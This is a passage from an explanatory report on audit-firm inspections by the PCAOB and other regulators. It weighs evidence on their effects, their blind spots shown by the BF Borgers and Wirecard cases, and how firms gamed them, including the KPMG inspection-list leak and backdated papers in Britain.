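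The evidence that the backchecks themselves improved accuracy is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, but not at those under the new one. Duflo and colleagues think these firms realised they could be checked at old-system factories, where they had not expected it, while auditors under the new system had known about the checks for nearly two years. They call this evidence tentative.

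The backchecks alone exposed the problem, because nobody could have known how many reports were false without an independent measurement. The PCAOB's inspectors work from the auditor's file and have no such measurement. American companies also still choose and pay their auditors, so the 80% reduction in false reports is weak evidence of what inspection achieves without the other reforms.

### Whether investors trust the accounts more

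If investors trust a company's accounts, news of its profits should move the share price more. Suppose a company announces higher earnings than analysts expected. Investors who believe the figure will pay more for the shares, while those who suspect the managers of inflating it will hold back. The same applies to bad news. Economists call the strength of this reaction the earnings response coefficient:

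*unusual change in share price = earnings response coefficient × earnings surprise*

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) estimated how the response of share prices to earnings surprises changed when inspections began. It measured the change in share price over the three days around each earnings announcement, adjusted for the market's movement, and defined the surprise as the difference between actual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. This measure suits the problem because investors should react more strongly to earnings only once more credible figures appear, whereas a company's share price could rise as soon as Congress announced a reform.

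The main comparison is between 4,289 companies with large American auditors and 579 foreign companies, also listed in the United States, whose foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Before inspections began, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the first group's share prices by 3.7%. Afterwards it moved them by 4.4%, an increase of 19.5% relative to the foreign companies.

The timing is consistent with inspections having strengthened investors' reaction to earnings. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Gipper and colleagues found no clear effect when fieldwork for the limited inspections ended in 2003, a weak effect after the PCAOB published the reports, and a stronger one after the full inspections. Profitable companies accounted for nearly all of the increase. The researchers had expected this because investors react little to the earnings of loss-making companies.

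Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could also explain the increase. New rules on audit committees and executives' certifications applied to the foreign companies at the same time, so they should not account for the difference between foreign and American companies. The rule requiring an auditor's opinion on internal controls is harder to rule out because it reached American companies first. But companies worth less than about $75 million were exempt from it, and their increase was at least as large as that of bigger companies.

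The increase was, if anything, smaller at Arthur Andersen's former clients than at other companies. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that investors had recovered from the Enron scandal, because Andersen's former clients had the most trust to regain and should have shown the largest increase.

The PCAOB took three years to work through the smaller American auditors, so the researchers could run a second test without foreign companies. They compared clients whose auditor had already been inspected with clients whose auditor was still waiting. After an inspection, a 1% surprise moved prices by about 4.7%, an increase of 28% from the same starting point. But the test had only 1,338 annual observations, and the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for fixed differences between companies. Few companies in the sample had data from both before and after the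 inspection.

For clients of the larger auditors, the researchers also examined trading in the days around the filing of annual accounts. Unusual trading rose by 14.6%, which again suggests that investors were paying more attention to the figures.

This is strong evidence that inspection made accounts more credible, but investors may have been too optimistic about the audits. The comparison is also with peer review, and Gipper and colleagues accept that a much better version of it might have had the same effect.

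### Whether investors use the reports

Investors may trust accounts more because auditors are inspected, without learning much from any particular report. Research by Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton, summarised by Abbott and colleagues, found that foreign companies in countries that admit PCAOB inspectors have a lower estimated cost of raising money from shareholders. The contents of the auditors' inspection reports made little difference to that cost.

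Abbott and colleagues found that the contents of inspection reports do matter for small auditors. They studied listed companies that sold new shares between 2006 and 2019. These companies usually have to sell below the market price, because buyers worry that managers sell when they know the shares are overvalued. In 864 sales by clients of small auditors, the discount, which averaged about 10%, was 1.7 percentage points larger if the auditor's inspection report listed deficiencies. On shares with a market value of $20 million, that would cost the company an extra $340,000.

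Clients of poor auditors may be riskier in other ways, so some of this discount may be unrelated to the report. But the discount was concentrated among companies that few analysts follow, which makes sense because investors have less other information about them.

In 2,776 sales by clients of the larger auditors, the deficiency rate had no detectable relation to the discount. Every report on these firms contained deficiencies, so investors could not identify the good firms by looking for a clean report. Inspectors also review a much smaller share of a large firm's audits, so the result is less informative about any one client.

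Companies abroad seem to benefit when their auditor gets a clean inspection report. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that when an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside funding equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with assets of $200 million, that is $2.8 million in new funding and $1 million in investment. The effects were larger at companies that had trouble raising money, and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

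Shroff's design differs from Lamoreaux's. An earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, compares foreign companies that used inspected auditors, but were not themselves subject to American securities rules, with similar companies. This excludes most effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It does not fully separate certification from deterrence, because lenders may be responding to better accounts as well as to the published report. Lenders also made more use of loan terms tied to a borrower's accounts, which suggests they trusted the figures.

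### Costs and objections

Auditors have never much liked the system. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor (2009) called the PCAOB's inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional" (quoted in Gipper and colleagues). They criticised the board's incentives, composition and structure, and like other critics they thought it had given up expertise to gain independence. Westermann and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed auditors, and concluded that inspections had led firms to manage impressions and adopt "functionally stupid" working practices. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* quotes both accounts, but its own respondents came from the oversight boards.

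The inspectors' answers partly support the complaint about paperwork. The most common reaction they reported was more documentation, which 86% saw frequently or very frequently, compared with 64% for more testing. Some of this paperwork is useful to reviewers, but a firm that fears a finding has a reason to write down more than anyone needs, and the survey results can't show how much of the documentation is padding.

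Auditors also say that many findings are differences of professional judgement. The PCAOB replies, in a statement quoted in DeFond and Lennox's published article, that it issues findings when auditors have too little evidence, not when it disagrees with a reasonable judgement. The extra partner hours and the additional weaknesses that auditors discovered suggest that many findings concerned real gaps in the work. They do not show that every finding did, and a firm might add hours after an unfair criticism to avoid another.

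Companies pay for at least some of the extra work through higher audit fees, but the smaller firms' fees did not rise significantly after criticism of their work on controls. DeFond and Lennox suggest that these firms' clients care less about audit quality and would not pay more for it. If so, small firms have to absorb the cost or avoid the work. Some inspectors in the international survey thought that auditors gave more weight to keeping fees low than to improving audits.

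In a 2011 paper, DeFond and Lennox found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved audit quality by driving some small, low-quality firms to stop auditing listed companies. Average quality can rise this way even if no remaining auditor becomes more careful. The finding concerns the whole Act, and inspections were only one of the new burdens it placed on small firms. Investors are probably better off without the worst auditors, but small companies have fewer firms to choose from and may therefore pay more.

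None of these researchers weighed the benefits of inspection against its full costs, and Gipper and colleagues say they do not show a net benefit. The evidence supports inspections more clearly than it supports any particular number of them.

Most of the American data also come from the board's first decade. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes recent cuts to the PCAOB's staff and resources and a less assertive approach. It also quotes a large law firm's view that there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. If the surveyed inspectors are right that auditors respond mainly to the prospect of public criticism and penalties, auditors now have less reason to respond than when researchers measured these effects.

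## What inspections miss

A bad audit can escape inspectors because they never select it, because they review the wrong part of its file, or because the file contains false evidence that looks sound. Sometimes the auditing standards don't require the test that would have exposed the error, so inspectors have no grounds to object. When inspectors find a bad audit, their report may come out too late to protect anyone. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors would allow boards to review more files, but it would not make forged evidence, such as a fake bank letter, easier to recognise.

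### Audits and areas that nobody opens

Inspectors examine only a few of every hundred audits at the largest American firms. German coverage is not much better. Germany had 2,259 public-interest entities at the end of 2019, according to *Abschlussprüfungsgesellschaften und ihr Aufsichtssystem*, the German government's September 2020 answer to questions from members of parliament. About 1,200 of them were savings and cooperative banks with their own auditing bodies. The Auditor Oversight Body (APAS) inspected audit files from 62 companies that year, or about one in 17 of the remaining entities. If APAS chose at random, a company would have a slightly better than even chance of going ten years without an inspection of its audit.

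Uninspected audits may be worse than inspected ones. In the PCAOB's separate programme for brokerages, 70% of the audits inspected in 2023 had a deficiency, up from 58% the year before. Accounting Today reports that the board attributed this partly to the 18 firms it was inspecting for the first time, because first inspections have typically produced high deficiency rates.

American coverage may also shrink. According to Canadian Accountant, the fee that funds the PCAOB has fallen by 18.4% to $306 million, and the board is expected to cut its audit inspection staff substantially.

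Being selected does not mean that inspectors read the part of the file that matters. In 2021 they examined ten audits by BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that the SEC later shut down. They looked at revenue in nine of them but at cash in only five and inventory in two, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). The chances multiply:

*chance of exposing a bad check in a given year = chance that inspectors select the audit × chance that they open the relevant area × chance that the file reveals the fault*

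Suppose an auditor checks a company's cash inadequately every year. If inspectors select one audit in 17 each year, read the cash section in half of those, and can see the fault in half of the sections they read, they would expose it about once in 68 years. Risk-based selection improves the odds for companies that look risky, but a successful fraud can make a company look unusually healthy.

### Reading a check and repeating it

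Suppose a company reports €500 million in a foreign bank, and the audit file contains a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. An inspector can see that the auditor asked for confirmation, that the letter arrived before the auditor signed the opinion, and that the amounts agree. All of this would still be true if someone at the company had forged the letter, and the inspector would pass the audit. To discover the forgery, someone has to contact the bank at an address the company did not supply.

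An inspector who reads the record of a check learns whether the auditor's work was good enough, assuming the record is true. Repeating the check would test that assumption, but PCAOB inspectors mostly read the records. They see the same documents the auditor saw, so a forgery that deceived a careful auditor will probably deceive them too.

Reading the file works better against a dishonest auditor, at least a careless one, because false records often contradict each other. American auditors must describe in their published opinion how they dealt with the most difficult parts of an audit. In five of seven Borgers audits, inspectors found that this description did not match the file. The PCAOB later fined a former Borgers partner $15,000, partly for authorising opinions that described procedures nobody had performed (CPA Practice Advisor, *Ex-BF Borgers Partner's Bad Auditing Judgment Results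 in $15,000 Fine*). A more careful auditor would have made the two records agree. Some auditors go further and doctor the file itself. The PCAOB found that one had given inspectors altered, backdated papers in both 2020 and 2023.

Repeating an auditor's check has limits too. A bank can confirm an old balance years later, but an inspector can't recount last December's stock. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading because they usually went back within a couple of weeks. Redoing an estimate also does little to show whether the first one was sound, since two honest people can value the same business quite differently. And a corrupt bank employee could lie to the inspector as easily as to the auditor.

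Direct checks by regulators would work best for facts that outsiders hold, such as bank balances and debts owed by customers. A regulator with the legal power to write to banks could confirm a few hundred balances a year, probably at modest cost. Even a few such checks would give auditors and companies a new reason to worry about false evidence.

### Faults that the standards allow

If the auditing standards don't require a test, its absence is not a deficiency, however useful the test might have been.

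None of the ten Borgers audits that inspectors reviewed in 2021 included an opinion on the client's internal controls, presumably because the clients were too small for the law to require one. If Borgers overlooked serious weaknesses in those controls, inspectors had no opinion to challenge.

Accounts can follow the rules and still give little warning of a collapse. American accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. Suppose a bank has $16 billion of shareholders' equity and bonds that cost $90 billion. Interest rates rise, and the bonds' market value falls to $75 billion. The balance sheet can properly show the $90 billion, with the lower value disclosed alongside. If depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank has to sell the bonds, and the $15 billion loss wipes out nearly all its equity.

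Silicon Valley Bank was in roughly this position when it failed in March 2023, two weeks after KPMG had given its accounts a clean opinion. An inspector could have read KPMG's work on the bonds and found nothing wrong with it. Auditors must also consider whether a company will survive the next year, so one can still argue that KPMG should have given a warning. But that judgment depends on a forecast, and a regulator would find it harder to prove a deficiency there than where an auditor had skipped a test.

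### Reports that arrive late

Inspection results appear long after the financial years they cover. In Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), Chris Vanover, a former assistant director at the PCAOB, notes that the Big Four inspection reports the board issued in late 2023 dealt with accounts for years generally ending in 2021. The PCAOB says it published the 2024 results for the six largest firms five months sooner than the previous year's, but the 2025 results did not appear until August 2026. International figures are no more recent. About 91% of the results in the survey that IFIAR released in April 2026 concerned financial years ending in 2023 or 2024.

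A delayed report matters less to the audit firm, which hears of a problem during the inspection. Investors and most directors choosing an auditor have to wait for the report. By the time they read about a bad audit, the firm has usually signed at least one more opinion for the same client.

Publishing inspection reports faster helps only if someone acts on them. The regulator can act before publication because it has the evidence long before the public does. Slow publication and slow regulatory action are therefore separate problems, and both occurred in the case of BF Borgers.

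### BF Borgers

BF Borgers audited small listed companies, many of them attracted by its low fees, and was briefly well known as the auditor of Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. It found that staff had copied working papers from earlier jobs, changed the dates, and documented planning meetings and reviews that never took place. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and Borgers agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

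Inspectors had known for years that BF Borgers's audits were bad. The table's entries for 2019 and 2021 come from the PCAOB's report, and those for 2017 and 2022 come from Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*. The Canadian dates come from CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024).

| Date | What happened |
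|---|---|
| 2017 | PCAOB inspectors find 7 of 7 audits deficient |
| 2019 | They find 8 of 9 deficient; the firm has 80 listed clients |
| 2021 | They find 10 of 10 deficient; the firm has 168 listed clients |
| 2022 | They find 11 of 11 deficient |
| December 2022 | The PCAOB completes its report on the 2021 inspection |
| November 2023 | Canada's regulator bars the firm from taking new listed clients there |
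| April 2024 | Canada's regulator ends the firm's right to audit Canadian listed companies |
| May 2024 | The SEC shuts down the firm's work for American listed companies |

In total, inspectors found 36 of the 37 audits they reviewed to be deficient. A small sample is enough to identify a firm like this. If half of its audits had been sound, a random sample of ten would contain only deficient audits about once in a thousand times. The inspectors chose risky audits rather than random ones, but that can hardly explain such a high share of deficient audits.

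The inspectors had also found out why the work was bad. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. Two people carried out about 96% of the final independent reviews, and neither appeared to know enough to do them. The reviewers shared a single login, so anyone with access could record a review under the initials "DA". The SEC later found that one employee had signed off papers as the junior auditor, the partner and the reviewer, all within seconds, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group. The inspectors had already seen how easy it was to falsify these records, though they may not have known how many were false.

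Every filing in the SEC's case came after the 2019 inspection. The details about workloads and reviewers were in Part II of the 2021 report, which the law kept confidential for at least a year, so the public could not have read them before December 2023. Part I revealed that all ten audits had failed and that the firm had four partners for 168 clients. These findings seem to have deterred few companies, as Vanover reports that the firm still had 173 listed clients in January 2024.

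Canada's regulator moved much faster. It inspected two Borgers files in 2023 and made 19 significant findings. In November it banned the firm from taking new clients and ordered it to accept an independent monitor and outside reviewers. The firm took on a new client anyway and completed two audits without an approved reviewer. By 8 April 2024 it had lost its right to audit Canadian listed companies.

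The comparison makes the Canadian regulator look somewhat better than it should, because Borgers had fewer than 50 clients in Canada, and ending a participation agreement is easier than bringing a disciplinary case or proving fraud. But the PCAOB can also bar a firm, and it had far more evidence than two files. Its response to Borgers failed, although its inspections had worked quite well.

### Wirecard

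Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that half its revenue and most of its profits did not exist. EY had given it clean opinions for nearly a decade.

Much of Wirecard's missing money was supposed to be in bank accounts in Asia. City A.M.'s *German regulator examines EY over Wirecard audits* cites a Financial Times report that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask a Singapore bank whether it held large sums for Wirecard. EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the bank accounts. EY also approved Wirecard's 2016 financial statements although its audit had raised some 20 issues, a few of them substantial, according to a special investigator for the German parliament cited in BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator*.

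An inspector who read the cash section of EY's Wirecard file could have noticed that there was no confirmation from the bank. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes how parliamentary investigators found serious failings by working from EY's own papers and emails. The inspector could have concluded from the file that EY had too little evidence, but could not have known that the money was missing unless someone wrote to the bank.

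KPMG came closer to repeating the check when Wirecard hired it for a special audit. It could not obtain bank documents for 2016 to 2018, according to the NZ Herald, and one of its auditors told the parliamentary inquiry that asking for them was not difficult. In June 2020 EY said it could not verify €1.9 billion of cash, and Wirecard collapsed the same month. The judge in the trial of Wirecard's former chief executive has said that if EY had acted differently, the affair would have emerged more than a year earlier.

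It is not publicly known whether a routine inspection ever reached the Wirecard file. APAS inspected EY every year, but the German government's answer gives only the number of companies whose files APAS opened, and German law binds APAS to secrecy about individual cases. APAS reportedly began looking at the Wirecard audits in October 2019, and its handling of the case later became controversial. In April 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and banned the firm from taking new audits of public-interest companies for two years. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to the Financial Times, APAS had concluded that the audits were at least negligent and in some cases grossly so.

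Investors cannot tell whether the inspectors read the cash section of the audit file. If they didn't, either because they never opened the file or because they skipped that section, their sample was too small to catch a disastrous audit at a large firm. If they read the section and passed it, they made a much worse mistake.

The Wirecard fraud would have been harder for inspectors to catch if EY had written to the bank and a conspirator had intercepted the letter and forged a reply. The file would then have contained the confirmation that an inspector looks for. Members of parliament asked whether a routine audit could have exposed the fraud or only a forensic investigation could, but the government declined to say while APAS was still investigating. German law requires auditors to plan their work so that, done conscientiously, it would detect material misstatements, including fraudulent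 ones. EY therefore could not argue that detecting fraud was outside its job.

### The case for the inspectors

Inspectors can fairly say that finding fraud at the audited company is not their job. The German government says APAS reads files to find out whether an audit firm's quality control system works. RTÉ reports that EY has blamed a sophisticated global fraud for the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard's accounts, and it would be unfair to blame an inspector for missing a forgery he had no power to investigate.

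This is a good answer to complaints about forged evidence, but it doesn't help much with Borgers or Wirecard. The auditors at Borgers had not done the work, whether or not their clients were honest. At Wirecard, the missing bank confirmation was the kind of audit fault that inspectors are supposed to look for.

Defenders of inspection also point out that the public hears about failures but not about the ones that inspection prevented. A partner who writes to the bank because an inspector might read the file may stop a fraud in its first year or discourage managers from trying it. Successes are occasionally visible, as when one of BDO's clients corrected its accounts in connection with the 2025 inspection, according to the PCAOB (2026). Auditors also work extra hours after a finding, which suggests that inspection prevents some failures. But people could make the same argument about an inspection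 system that prevented nothing, so it needs to be tested.

A regulator can't observe a prevented failure at any one company, but it could detect the effect of inspections by comparing groups of companies. It could choose some audits at random for more frequent inspection, then count later restatements and frauds in both groups. If 1% of companies restate in a normal year and more frequent inspection cuts that to 0.5%, the regulator would need about 4,700 yearly observations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take time to collect.

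Regulators could study what inspections miss at lower cost by using records they already have. Thirty-five of the regulators in IFIAR's survey track whether their findings lead to the discovery of a material misstatement. After every large collapse, regulators could also disclose whether inspectors had examined the company's audit, which areas they reviewed and what they concluded. If the audits of failed companies had passed inspection about as often as other audits of similar risk, inspection results would give very little warning of collapse. Regulators could also take a random sample of audit files that had passed and check the bank evidence with the banks themselves, which would show how often it was false.

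Borgers' former clients had to find new auditors, and some had to have old accounts audited again before they could use them in new filings. Those second audits could also show how often accounts are wrong when hardly anyone has checked them. The more errors the new auditors found, the more investors were harmed by the years of delay between the first bad inspection and the ban. If they found few, the delay did less harm than the number of filings suggests.

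## How audit firms adapt to being inspected

American auditors report that a PCAOB finding hurts their pay, promotion prospects and reputation, and most partners try to predict which of their audits the board will inspect. Bhaskar cites both results, from research by Houston and Stefaniak, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior*. Without consequences, auditors could ignore the findings. But inspectors see only a few files, and an auditor can make those files look better without improving her audits in general. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

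Suppose a partner expects inspectors to examine how her team tested a client's goodwill. She could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the partner does | Effect on her audits |
|---|---|---|
| Better auditing | Tests the client's forecasts more thoroughly | This audit improves, and others may too |
| Better documentation | Writes a fuller account of the same tests | Little changes, though reviewers can follow the work more easily |
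| Moving effort | Takes staff from another client to work on this one | This audit improves and the other may get worse |
| Deception | Writes a paper afterwards and pretends it was part of the audit | Nothing improves, and inspectors form a false view of the work |

The categories overlap a little. For example, an auditor who has to write down why she accepted a forecast may notice that she had no good reason.

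All four responses can lower the deficiency rate, so a fall in the rate does not show which of them firms have chosen. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Big Four's rate would have been 17% in 2025 if it had followed its trend since 2022, or 14% with 2022 left out. The actual rate was 8%. Better auditing could explain the extra fall, but so could better paperwork, more accurate guesses about which audits will be inspected, or more lenient inspectors.

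### Partners who know they are next

Using confidential PCAOB data, Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that partners could often predict which of their audits their own firm would inspect. Their teams concentrated effort on those audits, which made a favourable rating more likely. Teams also increased their effort after an unfavourable rating, and the increase lasted several years.

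The evidence is less clear on whether the extra effort made the accounts more reliable. In an early draft, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, Aobdia and Petacchi found no associated change in audit fees or in the quality of the accounts, and suggested that teams might simply be working less efficiently. A later version, *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that the accounts improved, but only at firms whose internal inspections the PCAOB considered effective. The researchers thought the extra hours at other firms probably went into "excessive documentation".

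The published article reports some improvement in the year of the inspection. After a bad rating, the accounts improved if the PCAOB had not found the firm's internal programme deficient. The finding that partners anticipated inspections is more secure than the one about quality, because it appears in every version of the paper.

Predictable inspections can make a firm's results look much better than its audits are. Suppose a partner has five clients, and each audit has a 20% chance of a serious fault. She correctly guesses which audit the firm will inspect and moves staff to it, which cuts the chance of a fault to 5% for that audit but raises it to 25% for each of the other four. If many partners do this, the firm's inspectors will find faults in about 5% of the audits they open, although the true rate across all these partners' audits has risen to 21%.

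Firms report very good results from their internal inspections. According to PwC's *Our focus on audit quality*, 97% of the 199 audits in its 2024 internal inspections complied with the requirements. For roughly the same year, PCAOB inspectors found 10 of 64 PwC audits (16%) deficient. The PCAOB chooses riskier audits and may apply a stricter standard, so the predictability of inspections may not explain much of the gap.

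### Predicting the PCAOB

Partners know less about the PCAOB's choices than about their own firm's, but public data are quite a good guide. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) describes how Aobdia, Li, Ramesh and Shen identified when PCAOB staff opened company filings on the SEC's website. The SEC records the internet address of every computer that opens a filing, and the researchers identified the PCAOB's addresses. Their data cover 2007 to 2016 and contain 46,101 observations, each for one company and its auditor in one year.

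The researchers checked whether PCAOB searches for a company coincided with inspections of its audit, since the PCAOB can look up a company without inspecting its audit. For audit firms inspected every three years, PCAOB searches were 61% to 132% higher in inspection years than in other years. In the transcripts of a criminal trial, the researchers also found the names of 40 KPMG clients that the PCAOB had selected for inspection.

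PCAOB staff paid more attention to companies after visible events such as a change of auditor, especially from a Big Four firm to a smaller one, or the departure of a chief financial officer. The departure of a chief executive made no apparent difference. Very large companies could expect an inspection of their audit almost every year.

*Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, the researchers' article, presents a model that uses only public data to predict which Big Four audits the PCAOB will inspect. Its predictions closely matched actual inspections. The researchers argue that the board relies too much on conspicuous events such as restatements and bankruptcies, perhaps to limit political costs. (A board that ignored a company whose finance chief had just left would look foolish if the company then collapsed.)

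Companies that the model predicted the PCAOB would choose were no more likely than others to restate their accounts later. The board may choose badly, but auditors can make similar predictions and may have prevented some restatements by taking more care over the audits they expected the board to inspect. The data end in 2016, and the PCAOB has since made more use of random selection, which no model can predict.

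### Where the extra hours come from

Extra work on an audit that is likely to be inspected helps that company's shareholders. It can hurt other companies' shareholders if the auditor takes the hours from their audits, and it helps less if the hours come from a riskier part of the same audit.

The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned their hours for an audit. Auditors who read that inspectors were likely to examine trade receivables, the money that customers owe, planned about seven more hours on them than auditors who read that this was unlikely, although the risk of a material misstatement was the same. The auditors also moved hours away from accounts that had a higher risk of misstatement but that inspectors were less likely to examine.

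Bhaskar tested how inspections affect auditors who must divide limited effort between two clients. In a laboratory game, 96 paid participants each audited one riskier and one safer client over 20 rounds. About half faced inspections, with a 47.5% chance in each round of an inspection at the riskier client and a 2.5% chance at the safer one. Participants caught making too little effort paid a penalty, which the experimenter announced to the group at the end.

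Bhaskar set the payments so that inspections did not change the most profitable strategy. Participants facing inspections nevertheless put more effort into the riskier client, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale compared with 2.5 without inspections. Their effort on the safer client hardly changed (2.3 compared with 2.4), but they made worse decisions about it, more often approving its accounts after a warning that was 90% likely to be right. Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety that focused their attention on the client inspectors would probably choose.

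The evidence about the safer client is somewhat fragile. When Bhaskar excluded rounds in which participants were bankrupt, the difference between participants with and without inspections was no longer statistically significant. A further experiment that gave participants more effort to allocate suggested that the harm arises only when auditors are short of time, as they often are in the weeks after a company's year-end.

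Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, found a similar pattern in real audits. Where an inspection was more likely, auditors worked harder and reported more weaknesses in the client's controls, and the company was less likely to restate its accounts later. Auditors were also more likely to resign from these clients. Auditors neglected clients with a lower risk of inspection, but only when staff were most stretched. This suggests that risk-based selection does draw effort away from lower-risk clients, but probably not all the time. The lower likelihood of restatement is evidence that some of the extra work improved the audits and was not just paperwork.

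### The KPMG leak

PCAOB inspectors found 23 of 50 KPMG audits deficient in their 2013 inspections. The firm's deficiency rate rose to 46%, from 34% the year before, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021). KPMG made better inspection results a priority, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits for the PCAOB. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what happened next, and KPMG has admitted the facts in it.

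Before Sweet left the PCAOB, he copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year, the areas inspectors would examine and the criteria for choosing audits. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues took him to lunch and asked about the inspections. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, who ran the national office responsible for audit quality, told him the next day to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". Within days Sweet had given the list to his manager, Thomas Whittle, who sent it on to Middendorf. By then, the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list.

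The list came too late for KPMG to alter much, because it had already locked all but two of the files, and nobody appears to have changed any. Whittle instead used the list to coach partners, having Sweet tell them why the board had chosen their audits so that they could tailor their answers to the inspectors' concerns. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the 2016 inspections, and Sweet gave the consultant the PCAOB's confidential criteria.

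In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, was angry about missing a promotion. He phoned Cynthia Holder, a friend who had left the board for KPMG the previous summer, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients on the board's new inspection list. KPMG had already issued its opinions on all of them, but their files were still open. Auditing standards allowed 45 days after the opinion to assemble the final file. This time was meant for administration, because the auditors should have finished testing and gathering evidence before signing.

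Seven of the 13 were banks in a KPMG programme that monitored how its auditors tested loan loss allowances, which are banks' estimates of the lending they will not recover. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the seven files and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make. A partner, David Britt, hid the purpose by telling the teams for all 35 banks in the programme that the work was routine.

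The inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on loan losses, but in 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance. Among the audits whose files Sweet had reviewed, they singled out two as unusually good. Whittle began to worry that if KPMG could not get the next list, the deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain why. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks instead and found deficient work on the allowance in six. The banks were different, so the comparison is not exact, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

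In early 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list and then a final list of 47 audits. KPMG was still working on these audits, so it could improve the files far more than in 2016. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". Sweet warned one partner that inspectors had chosen her audit, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential PCAOB information. The inspectors had not noticed the cheating, but her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone could change the relevant files.

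KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty covered both the illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams. Auditors had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in a web link, which let them pass with less than 25% of their answers correct. Some of the cheating was on training the SEC had ordered after an earlier KPMG audit failure.

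The criminal case ultimately failed, though prosecutors at first won convictions. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty, and Middendorf and Wada went to trial. The jury acquitted both men of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

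Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property. While the appeals were pending, the Supreme Court and then the appeals court interpreted "property" more narrowly in other cases, including one about a health agency's confidential plans for new rules. In a July 2023 filing, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were property, because the lists had value only for regulation (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Motion Information Statement*). The appeals court returned the case in December so that prosecutors could drop it (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023).

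The trial court also vacated the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty. Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

The dispute was about the meaning of "property", not whether the leak had happened. In 2021, the SEC had barred Whittle from practising before it for breaching professional ethics rules, which do not depend on the wire fraud law. Someone who leaked an inspection list today could still lose their career, but prosecutors would find it harder to send them to prison.

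### False papers in Britain

KPMG staff in Britain deceived inspectors by creating documents for them and presenting these as part of the original audit. An independent tribunal found that they had done this in two inspections, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022).

In 2015, inspectors reviewed KPMG's audit of Regenersis, an electronics repair company, from the previous year. Two KPMG employees helped create a misleading paper about goodwill that described audit work nobody had done. In 2017, inspectors reviewed the 2016 audit of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing group that collapsed in January 2018. After the audit, staff wrote minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test, then told inspectors that both had been written during the audit.

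The tribunal found four people dishonest. It excluded them from the accountants' institute for seven to ten years and fined them between £30,000 and £250,000. It severely reprimanded a junior colleague who had followed instructions to create false minutes, finding that he had lacked integrity but not been dishonest. The director who led the Regenersis audit settled beforehand and admitted recklessly misleading the inspectors, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

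KPMG accepted responsibility for its staff's misconduct. The tribunal reduced the firm's fine from £20 million to £14.4 million because KPMG had reported the misconduct itself and cooperated. It also ordered an independent review of how the firm deals with inspectors.

The FRC did not allege in this case that either audit was bad or that either company's accounts were wrong, though it fined KPMG separately in 2023 over the Carillion audits themselves. A forged record may describe a test that nobody did, or a meeting that took place but that nobody wrote up at the time. Inspectors cannot easily tell which, and after a forgery they have reason to doubt the rest of the file.

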